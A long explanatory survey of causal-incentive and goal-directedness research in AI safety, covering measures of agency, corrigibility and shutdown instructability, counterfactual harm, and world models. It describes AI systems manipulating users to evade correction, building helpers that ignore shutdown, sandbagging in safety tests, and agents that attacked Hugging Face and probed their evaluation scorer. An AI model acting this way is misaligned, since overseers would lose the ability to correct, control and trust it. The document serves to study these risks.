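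The simple model is a valid abstraction if the following two calculations always agree:

- Intervene in the detailed model, work out the results, and translate them.
- Translate the intervention, apply it in the simple model, and work out the results.

The abstraction is strong if every intervention in the simple model also has a counterpart in the detailed one. A group counts as a collective agent if a valid simple model represents it as one agent that responds rationally to some utility function.

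For the actor and critic, let $s_a$ be the probability that action a leads to state 1 instead of state 0. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the probabilities of a reward in the two states. The critic's best score for an action is the expected reward:

$q(a) = (1 − s_a)r_0 + s_a r_1$

The actor picks the action with the higher score. A single agent that maximises reward would compare the same two numbers, so it would always make the same choice if it broke ties the same way. For example, suppose a reward has probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1, and the two actions lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.7. The scores are 0.26 and 0.66, so both models choose the second action. If we swap the effects of the actions, the scores swap too, and both models choose the first.

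Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part system and that the model's agent maximises the reward. This justifies applying the single-agent criterion, which now allows an ICI on the state. The result explains why the system as a whole has an incentive to influence the state, although neither the actor nor the critic has one under the same criterion.

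The proof covers one step with two actions and two states, and it assumes that the critic always gives the best scores. A critic in a real system has to learn the scores and may get them wrong. The one-agent model also has no variable for the critic, so it can't represent an intervention on the critic. If an engineer froze the critic's scores, the actor would keep following them after the world had changed, and the one-agent model would make wrong predictions.

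### When a shared goal is not enough

Agents that want the same thing don't necessarily form a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay at a payoff of 1. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the one-agent model is not a valid abstraction of the pair.

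It becomes valid if each agent assumes, when choosing, that the other will adapt to its choice. Whether the pair acts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as what they want. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* does not account for how they reason when it groups decisions by their shared utility.

A second result gives conditions under which no collective agent can emerge. Any variable can be said to optimise a utility that never changes, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between some settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that parts whose mechanisms never respond to others can't together form a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if the translation of its inputs loses no information. This result helps little with groups of AI agents that learn from one another, because their mechanisms do respond.

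For such groups, one could instead measure how well a one-agent model predicts what the group does. Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's preferences. They then tested how well the model predicted pollution under 500 new interventions when it treated each country as an agent. They compared its predictions with those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

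| Voting method | Error of the model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that encourage honest voting | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The researchers already knew that the one-agent description was exact for the method with payments, so the low error there mainly confirms that the network could learn the translation. The median result is more informative because they had no such guarantee for that method. The poor result for the random method fits the idea that a country ruled by a different citizen each time has no stable preferences. However, the researchers also chose the form of the countries' utility functions, so a high error could instead mean that they chose the wrong form.

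### What counts as a mechanism?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers. Their example is a mouse that sees where the cheese is and runs towards it. The procedure finds no agent if the diagram treats the location of the cheese as an ordinary variable, but it finds one if a modeller relabels variables in the same causal structure as mechanisms.

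Kenton and colleagues give a partial answer based on repeated trials. They count a change as a change of mechanism if it lasts for many trials rather than one. This works for an animal in a laboratory or a learning algorithm in a simulator, where the experimenter can separate learning from testing.

It is less clear how to classify a language model. A sentence in its prompt can describe a lasting change in the world, as in the tests of intention on GPT-4, but the sentence is also just one more observation. The same model, with fixed weights, could count as an agent if we treat the sentence as a mechanism and as a non-agent if we treat it as an observation.

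The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

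"Discovering Agents" treats each description as reasonable in its own context, but an incomplete model could mislead an auditor. In the recommender example, suppose the auditor can observe posts and opinions but not clicks. The recommender would adapt to changes in how posts affect opinions, so the procedure would label opinion as its utility. The auditor would conclude that the recommender pursues extreme opinions for their own sake, when it pursues them only to get clicks.

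### Frozen policies and the cost of retraining

A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy usually isn't an agent once its weights are frozen.

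This makes the procedure less useful for examining a finished system. In the CoinRun experiments described earlier, the original agent ignored a coin that researchers had moved, but an agent trained with the coin in varied places went to it. A test of the training process would therefore suggest that the coin was the goal, although the original agent did not pursue it.

Testing the training process also requires many runs. To establish that an arrow is absent, the experimenter has to try every combination of the other mechanisms. In the mouse example, position and utility each depend on one binary variable, so each has four possible deterministic rules, and together they make 16 environments. If ten such variables followed the decision, there would be 4¹⁰ environments, or about a million, and a system that adapts only through training would need a separate training run for each. Kenton and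 colleagues note that more efficient discovery methods exist and suggest that the procedure is best suited to software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

They did not run the discovery algorithm on a trained neural network. Their examples, including the mouse, are thought experiments in which they worked out the optimal responses mathematically. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues described the algorithm as "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice" and proposed a graded measure of goal-directedness instead. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language-model agents only as a possible application. None of the three papers reports using the algorithm on a large model.

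## How goal-directed is a given system?

The discovery procedure only determines whether or not a system contains an agent, but many systems fall in between. A mouse that goes towards the cheese four times out of five seems to want it, though less clearly than a mouse that always goes towards it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

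### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In the main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. Reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best policy is to go to the cheese every time. But real mice make mistakes, and a prediction that rules out mistakes fails completely as soon as one occurs.

The measure therefore uses a family of predictions, one for each level of success. For every expected utility that some policy can reach, the family contains the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does. Entropy is the mathematical measure of randomness, so the result is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision, the policies in the family have the form

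$p(d | s) = exp(β E(U | d, s)) / \sum_{d'} exp(β E(U | d', s))$

where s is what the system observes and d is an action. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one.

MEG is the amount by which the best-fitting policy in this family beats a uniform guess at predicting the system's actions:

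$MEG_U(π) = max_p E_{\pi}(\sum_D (log p(D | observations) − log(1/n_D)))$

Here π is the system's actual policy, and $n_D$ is the number of options at decision D. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If a mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time and a policy in the family predicts this move with probability q, the policy's advantage over a uniform guess is 0.9 log q + 0.1 log(1 − q) + 0.693.

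| β | Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Advantage over a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.280 |
| 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.091 |

The best fit is at β = log 3 (about 1.10), where the predicted chance equals the real one, so the mouse scores 0.368. The minimum score is 0, which means the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. The maximum for one choice between two options is log 2 (about 0.693), which a mouse that always succeeds would score. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, a mouse succeeds 80% of the time and scores 0.19.

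The score also depends on how much the circumstances vary. A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time. No policy in the family predicts its moves better than a uniform guess, so the mouse scores 0 for the cheese. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.693.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.368, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the measure shows how unlikely it is that a system's performance is accidental, and reliable failure is no more accidental than reliable success. They also mention a signed version, which is negative for any system that does worse than random and would give this mouse a score of −0.368.

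Multiplying all utilities by a constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the score. A system scores 0 for an outcome it can't influence. The maximum score increases with the number of decisions, so scores from problems of different sizes aren't directly comparable. For example, the maximum for ten choices between two options is 6.93.

### When the goal is unknown

An auditor may suspect that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The auditor can then choose a set of candidate utility functions and take the highest score among them. The set can also include every utility function over a chosen target variable. For the cheese, there are effectively only three: wanting it, avoiding it and being indifferent to it.

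The measure can't always distinguish means from ends. If a variable blocks every path between a system's decisions and a later target, the system scores at least as high for that variable as for the target. An auditor can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long-term outcome, but a high score doesn't show which of the two is the system's ultimate goal. The recommender of polarising posts is similarly ambiguous. It scores 0.693 both for getting clicks and for making users extreme, because always showing polarising posts is the best policy for either goal.

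For systems that act repeatedly, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm:

1. Choose a starting value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the policy in the family that has this β. The value of each action includes later rewards, on the assumption that later actions will be random to a similar degree.
3. Compare the expected utility of this policy with that of the system. If the system does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower β.
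4. Repeat until the two are equal, then calculate the score.

The 90% mouse, for example, has an expected utility of 0.8, while the policy with β = 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.46, so β has to rise. When the utility function is known, there is only one peak, and the algorithm finds it. When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can stop at a utility function that isn't the best, so the result is a lower bound. The algorithm does not need a causal graph, but the auditor must be able to run different policies in the system's environment.

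### An experiment in a grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithm in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes it up one square. The agent gets a reward of 10 on the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to strips that ran one to four squares along the top row and the last column. They then scored the optimal policy for each version:

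| Length of goal region | Score for the real reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They expected the score for the real reward to fall as the goal got easier, because more policies do well at an easy task. It mostly fell, but rose slightly at the end. The other score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal of only those squares predicts its behaviour better. In the first row, the search found nothing as good as the real reward, which shows the lower bound can be too low.

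The other experiment used policies that sometimes acted at random. With 10% random actions, the score for the real reward was only 2.4, and with 50% it was 0.20. For an unknown utility function, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The cliff may explain why the score for the real reward was so low at 10%. The policies in the family make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, but random actions are chosen regardless of how much reward they lose. An agent that often lands on the cliff has a low expected utility, so the algorithm matches it with a much more random policy.

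### Back to ordinary causal models

The discovery procedure depends on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms, so MacDermott and colleagues defined MEG in ordinary causal models, which have no mechanism variables. They also treat a utility function as a hypothesis about the system, whereas the procedure searches for utilities among the variables already in the model. MEG needs only a policy and an environment, so it can also score a trained network with fixed weights.

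But it no longer tests whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. This brings back the problem of the rock that blocks a pipe. If we treat the rock's size as a decision, and no other size would block the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score for blocking it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of every level would have scored well for collecting coins, because the coin was always at the end in training. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if they differ in their first action and so end up in different situations.

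MacDermott and colleagues suggest also calculating MEG under interventions, but leave this to later work. The examples of the rock and the mouse that always goes left suggest this would help, because neither would score well for its supposed goal once the size of the pipe or the location of the cheese varied.

### Is the score objective?

The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of conditions. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. A system can also score low because the measurement leaves out the variable it pursues.

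Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In one of their examples, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to look for cheese as any other. MEG is 0, but they object that it would be 0 whatever the mouse did, so the score doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. This is correct, but it is only a problem if one takes 0 to mean that there is no goal. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

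Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. These goals get the same score until someone tests the mouse in a situation where they lead to different actions, and one could always draw further distinctions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues claim little more than this, since they describe MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a particular set of variables provides.

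Both also treat an agent's goals as separate from those of other agents, which Rajcic and Søgaard consider unrealistic. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may bluff by moving away from it, and the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Models of such reasoning quickly become too large to compute.

### Ability and willingness

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may be clumsy, or it may not be trying very hard, and MEG gives the same score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

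$GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)$

A model that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0. Suppose that a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its measuring skill would allow 17 cm, it scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. (These numbers are invented.)

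The researchers test each skill separately to estimate how well a model would perform if it used its full ability. In the tower task, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The model can measure a block any number of times. The researchers first ask it only to estimate one block's height, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

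There were four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** work this out and build the towers, although 20% of actions are replaced by random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears.
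- **Combined:** do all of this without being told the heights.

### What the language models did

In March and April 2025, the researchers ran each of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. No model clearly used its full abilities on the information gathering or combined tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached full goal-directedness within the margin of error. The paper shows the scores only in charts, but according to a forum comment titled *GDM paper*, the two best models scored above 95% and GPT-4 scored above 70%.

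Models mostly lost points by measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, then started building without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers.

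Everitt and colleagues tested whether the Gemini models did worse on the full task than on its subtasks because the full task took a longer conversation. When the models went through all the subtasks in a single conversation, they generally still did better than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. The models also ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered information better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

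These results depend on models doing their best on the small tasks. If a model is equally careless on the small tasks and the large one, the estimate of its ability falls and its score stays high. The scores also measure only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that measures each block once may be following earlier training to finish quickly and keep its answers short.

There seem to be no published scores on this measure for the leading models of 2026. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models in 2025 but could not score them systematically, because the models often invented the environment's replies. If the best models already scored above 95%, the same tasks would reveal little about newer models.

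Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a different method to test a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI has made openly available. The model had to find its way through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance, but adding an object that resembled a goal did. When the grid contained a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A model can therefore handle some changes in conditions well and others badly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far one can predict an AI system's choices from its observed behaviour.

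### Does a high score mean danger?

A highly goal-directed system can be harmless, for example if its goal is to stack blocks. Everitt and colleagues consider excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems to use unethical means to reach long-term goals, but that does not imply that a highly goal-directed system will use them. The forum commenter doubts that the measure can help forecast scheming, which he or she expects to require a different kind of goal-directedness, and considers it more useful for detecting models that perform below their ability in safety tests. That would work only if a model held back on the full task but not on the subtasks.

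The source of a goal also matters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. Measuring how well the agents pursued the goal in their prompt would not have shown that they would adopt a different one. The paper treats precise definitions for measuring an AI system's goals as an open problem.

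A system with a harmful goal may also behave well while that serves its purpose, and would then score highly for the goal its developers intended. Arghal and colleagues therefore recommend examining a model's internal states as well as its behaviour. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as some of the model's planned moves. But the researchers knew in advance which goal to look for, unlike an auditor searching for a hidden one.

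## Are the diagrams still used to make AI systems safer?

Researchers still use causal influence diagrams in AI safety work. They designed the diagrams to find harmful incentives in a training setup and remove them before training, but much of the current work no longer does this.

In 2021, Everitt and his colleagues wanted a formal theory of incentives. They worried about systems that avoid correction, manipulate their users or interfere with their own learning. By 2023, when Everitt, Fox and colleagues wrote their plain-language account, incentives had become one part of a wider theory of agents. They listed open problems, including when a system will use one observation as a proxy for another, how to give it an incentive to respond well to commands, and how to extend the criteria to many decisions and agents.

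The Causal Incentives Working Group still says its purpose is to design "safe and fair AI algorithms", but the emphasis of the papers it lists has changed. Of the eight papers from 2019 to 2021, three set out the general theory of incentives and three analyse specific training methods or safety proposals. Most of the eight papers from 2023 and 2024 define a concept, such as intention or agency, or develop the theory of games.

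The members' work from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. MONA applied the original reasoning to language models, and the work on collective agency began to address systems with several parts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the diagrams to state a safety problem, but one of its results weakens an assumption of the original programme. The paper describes the problem for question-answering systems, but any system may learn the wrong goal when two goals lead to the same optimal behaviour in training. A diagram of the training setup contains only the intended objective, so it could rule out an incentive that the trained system has.

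### Keeping the ability to shut a system down

The work that continues the early programme most directly is on human control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, studied corrigibility, which Soares and colleagues had described in 2015 as a willingness to accept correction without manipulating the people who give it. Carey and Everitt concentrated on a single instruction, the request to shut down. Their model is a structural causal influence model with the path

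$D_1 → H → D_2 → S → U$

$D_1$ is the system's early behaviour. H is the person's request, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. $D_2$ is the system's decision whether to obey. S records whether the system and any other systems it has created have actually shut down, and S = 0 means that they all have. U is the person's utility. Obeying and shutting down are separate variables because a system may try to obey and fail, for example if it has already created a helper that ignores the request.

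A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** it shuts down whenever the person asks, so $P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance:** it behaves in such a way that the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse.
- **Caution:** shutting it down does no harm on average, so $E(U_{S=0}) ≥ 0$, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

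Without the third condition, a system that had taken over an electricity network could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to switch it off.

Together, the conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. If continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least 0.

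The guarantee does not rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person could let it continue, because its overall effect is good.

They also compare instructability with "shutdown alignment", where a system shuts down whenever it should, whatever the person says. For example, continuing a conversation with a chatbot might have a utility of 1 for half its users and -1 for the other half, while shutting down has a utility of 0. A respectful chatbot leaves users' judgement alone and obeys them, which gives an expected utility of 0.5. A manipulative chatbot confuses users so that they all ask for the opposite of what is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It also achieves 0.5, so it is shutdown aligned.

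The two chatbots differ when users' values change. If users came to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot's expected utility in Carey and Everitt's model would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down. Alex Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because these systems don't obstruct people who change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove a version of this, showing that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it never does worse than shutdown under any change of values and behaviour that preserves the person's vigilance.

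### Four ways to train for control

Carey and Everitt then examine which objectives would produce such a system. Utility indifference gives the system a compensating reward when someone tells it to shut down, so it gains nothing by preventing or provoking the request. But until then it plans as if the request will never come, so it would build a helper that nobody can switch off if the helper added 1 to its normal reward.

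Causal indifference makes the system prepare for both instructions. It maximises

$E(R_N | do(H = 1)) + E(R_S | do(H = 0))$

where $R_N$ is the normal reward and $R_S$ is a penalty of k if anything is still running after a request to shut down. Building the helper now adds 1 to one term and subtracts k from the other, so a penalty above 1 prevents it. This is a path-specific objective that blocks the route from the system's early behaviour to the request. The system has no incentive to influence the request, but for the same reason it has no incentive to keep the person informed. Carey and Everitt can prove that it is instructable only by assuming that an indifferent system leaves people vigilant.

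Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the system a reason to learn what the person wants. But the system may ignore a correct instruction if its initial beliefs about the person's preferences were wrong, or if the person doesn't always act rationally.

Carey and Everitt themselves propose maximising any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. This works whenever some policy satisfies all three, but the conditions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility. They acknowledge that this is a difficulty, because corrigibility is meant to protect people from mistakes in the objective, and a designer who could write down the true utility could simply build a system to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or penalising irreversible effects, but expect that some existing methods will not guarantee vigilance.

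The respectful and manipulative chatbots have the same diagram, so a test that uses only the graph can't certify that a system is under control. The diagram still helps to state the problem and explain the indifference methods.

### From incentives to harm

An alternative to removing a harmful incentive is to penalise the harm itself. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm an action does as the utility that a person loses compared with what would have happened under a default action. If $\bar{a}$ is the default, the expected harm of action a is

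$E(max(0, U_{\bar{a}} − U_a))$

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment B cures 80% and kills the rest. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but some of the patients whom treatment B kills would have recovered without it. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

| | Patients who recover | Patients saved by treatment | Patients killed who would have recovered | Recovery rate minus harm |
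|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Treatment B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The last column weights harm by 1, but any positive weight would favour treatment A.

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant could remove all the risk by cancelling the investment and returning her $80. But if the returns are normally distributed, she would have received more than $80 about 58% of the time, and in all those cases cancelling would harm her compared with leaving the investment alone. A trade that always adds $10 to her return would leave the risk unchanged and never harm her.

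The choice of default can reverse the ranking, as it can for path-specific objectives. Suppose treatment B is already standard practice, and the two treatments' effects on a patient are independent. Switching to treatment A would then count as harming the 16% of patients whom only treatment B would have saved (0.8 × 0.2), while continuing with treatment B would count as harmless. The penalty would therefore favour treatment B, even though it kills some patients.

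The method also requires a structural causal model, because no trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can only give an upper bound on the harm. They prove that standard algorithms, which consider only actual outcomes, will choose harmful policies after certain changes in conditions. In a test with data from drug trials, their method chose less harmful doses without reducing the benefit.

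This work keeps the action, the utility and the counterfactuals of a causal influence diagram, but it doesn't use the graphical criteria for incentives. It could help a designer write a safer objective, provided the designer already knows what the user values and how the system's actions affect it.

### What a capable agent must know

Almost all the methods described so far require somebody to know what causes what in the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), at Google DeepMind, proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned this too if it can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment.

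The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. As a simple example, suppose that an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a machine part is faulty. An experimenter tells it that, with probability q, someone will first replace the part with a sound one. If the part is faulty with probability p, the agent should guess "faulty" as long as

$(1 − q)p > 0.5$

If the agent changes its guess when q reaches 0.375, p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter can then overheat the machine and repeat the test. If the agent changes its guess at a different point, it has learned that heat affects faults.

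The theorem covers almost all causal influence diagrams that meet its assumptions. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the experimenter recovers an approximate model. The main restriction is that the decision must not influence anything else that affects utility. A classifier that only labels images meets this condition, but a recommender that changes people's opinions does not. The restriction therefore excludes every diagram in which an agent could have an instrumental control incentive on anything except the utility itself. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

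The result gives safety researchers some support for describing a capable system with a causal model, even if nobody designed the system to use one. It also underlies the proof that a sufficiently capable and informed system is truthful whenever it is honest. But the theorem assumes a known utility function, so it doesn't show what an agent wants. When Everitt presented the result in May 2024, his slides still described the working group as concerned with the risks of powerful AI.

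Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, moved further from the diagrams. They used a Markov process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and action. They proved that an agent that can reach many different goals, each made up of several steps, must have learned these chances. If P is the true chance of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

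$|\hat{P} − P| ≤ \sqrt{2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))}$

where n is the largest number of steps in a goal. The agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with probability 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n = 11, and at most 0.07 when n = 101. No such model can be recovered from an agent that pursues only immediate goals.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The researchers still recovered a model with a low average error.

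Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans, or to apply definitions of intention, deception and harm. This could help with one of the main obstacles to using causal methods in practice. But their proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, and it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The extracted model also may not show which of two variables in the same state causes the other, which an influence diagram needs to include.

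### Predicting an agent under new conditions

An observer who can't extract an agent's causal model may be unable to predict the agent's next decision from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that an AI system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where researchers observe it. The system chooses the decision that its causal model predicts will work best, but the observer doesn't know that model.

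In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects whether the treatment succeeds. The observer knows how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and outcome. The AI then has to treat patients who are taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two causal models that fit the original data equally well give opposite predictions for these patients:

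| The AI's model | Success rate with treatment 0 | Success rate with treatment 1 | Treatment it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

No amount of data from the original patients would show which model the AI has. The data do limit the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 to between −0.4 and 0.8, but that range includes both positive and negative values, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

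The main results are inequalities of this kind. They show when an observer can rule out a decision, which would be useful if the decision were dangerous. The range tends to narrow when the new condition was already common in the data. The paper also proves that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI considers its own decisions fair or harmful.

The method again uses a structural causal model with a decision and a utility. In the early incentive analysis, an engineer knew the graph and derived what an optimal system might do, whereas here an observer tries to predict a system whose causal model is unknown. The observer's position is closer to that of someone testing a finished product, though the method still assumes that the system optimises a known utility.

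### Evidence of use in laboratories

Researchers at Google DeepMind have written or co-written much of this work, but that doesn't show that engineers there use the diagrams when preparing a model for release. The Causal Incentives Working Group offers a Python library and a package for drawing the diagrams. Its website doesn't list any deployed system designed with them. This is weak evidence that engineers don't use the diagrams, because the newest paper listed on the site is from 2024 and companies don't have to publish their internal design work.

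The problem that the diagrams were meant to address persists. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer in their evaluation worked. This finding doesn't establish whether anyone used an incentive diagram before the attack or in investigating it.

The existing criteria can describe the incentive. The scorer's rule affects the score, so an agent that doesn't know the rule may do better if it learns it, and the rule can therefore have value of information. If the agent can act to get this information and then use it, there is also a path

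action → information about the scorer → later action → score

and an instrumental control incentive on the information is possible. Learning the rule is not in itself reward tampering, since an agent may go on to exploit the rule without changing it.

A diagram could have shown engineers this incentive, but not necessarily the attack. Engineers who believed the agents could not reach outside websites would not have drawn an arrow from the agents' actions to Hugging Face. They would have needed to test the isolation.

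### Economics and incentives for AI agents

Outside AI safety, the diagrams are becoming a tool for modelling economies and computing systems. In May 2026, Sebastian Benthall and Alan Lujan extended structural causal influence models in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. Benthall belongs to the working group, so this use isn't entirely independent.

Their extension adds limits on what an agent can choose, and inputs whose probabilities the modeller can leave unspecified. It also lets modellers join small models into larger ones. For example, someone has $100 to spend over two years, with no other income and 10% interest on savings. If they spend $60 this year, they save $40 and have $44 next year. Only the savings connect the two years, so a modeller can first work out the best use of any amount next year, and then work out how much to spend now.

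The same framework can represent a memory that takes resources to maintain, or patience that changes over time. Benthall and Lujan want to use it to simulate public policy and to design information systems in which people and AI agents interact. They discuss reward tampering and manipulation as earlier applications. Their paper, however, covers only one agent at a time and leaves larger economies to future work.

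Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls the analysis in *Agent Incentives* "descriptive" because it identifies the incentives in an existing causal graph. He instead proposes creating new incentives while an agent is running. A personal AI agent that does well on checked tasks would receive more computing power, memory or authority, as an employee might earn a bonus or promotion.

The contrast is somewhat overstated, because Everitt and his colleagues also used their analysis to design new objectives, including the remedies for reward tampering and the path-specific objectives. But those remedies mostly remove incentives, whereas Su wants to add them.

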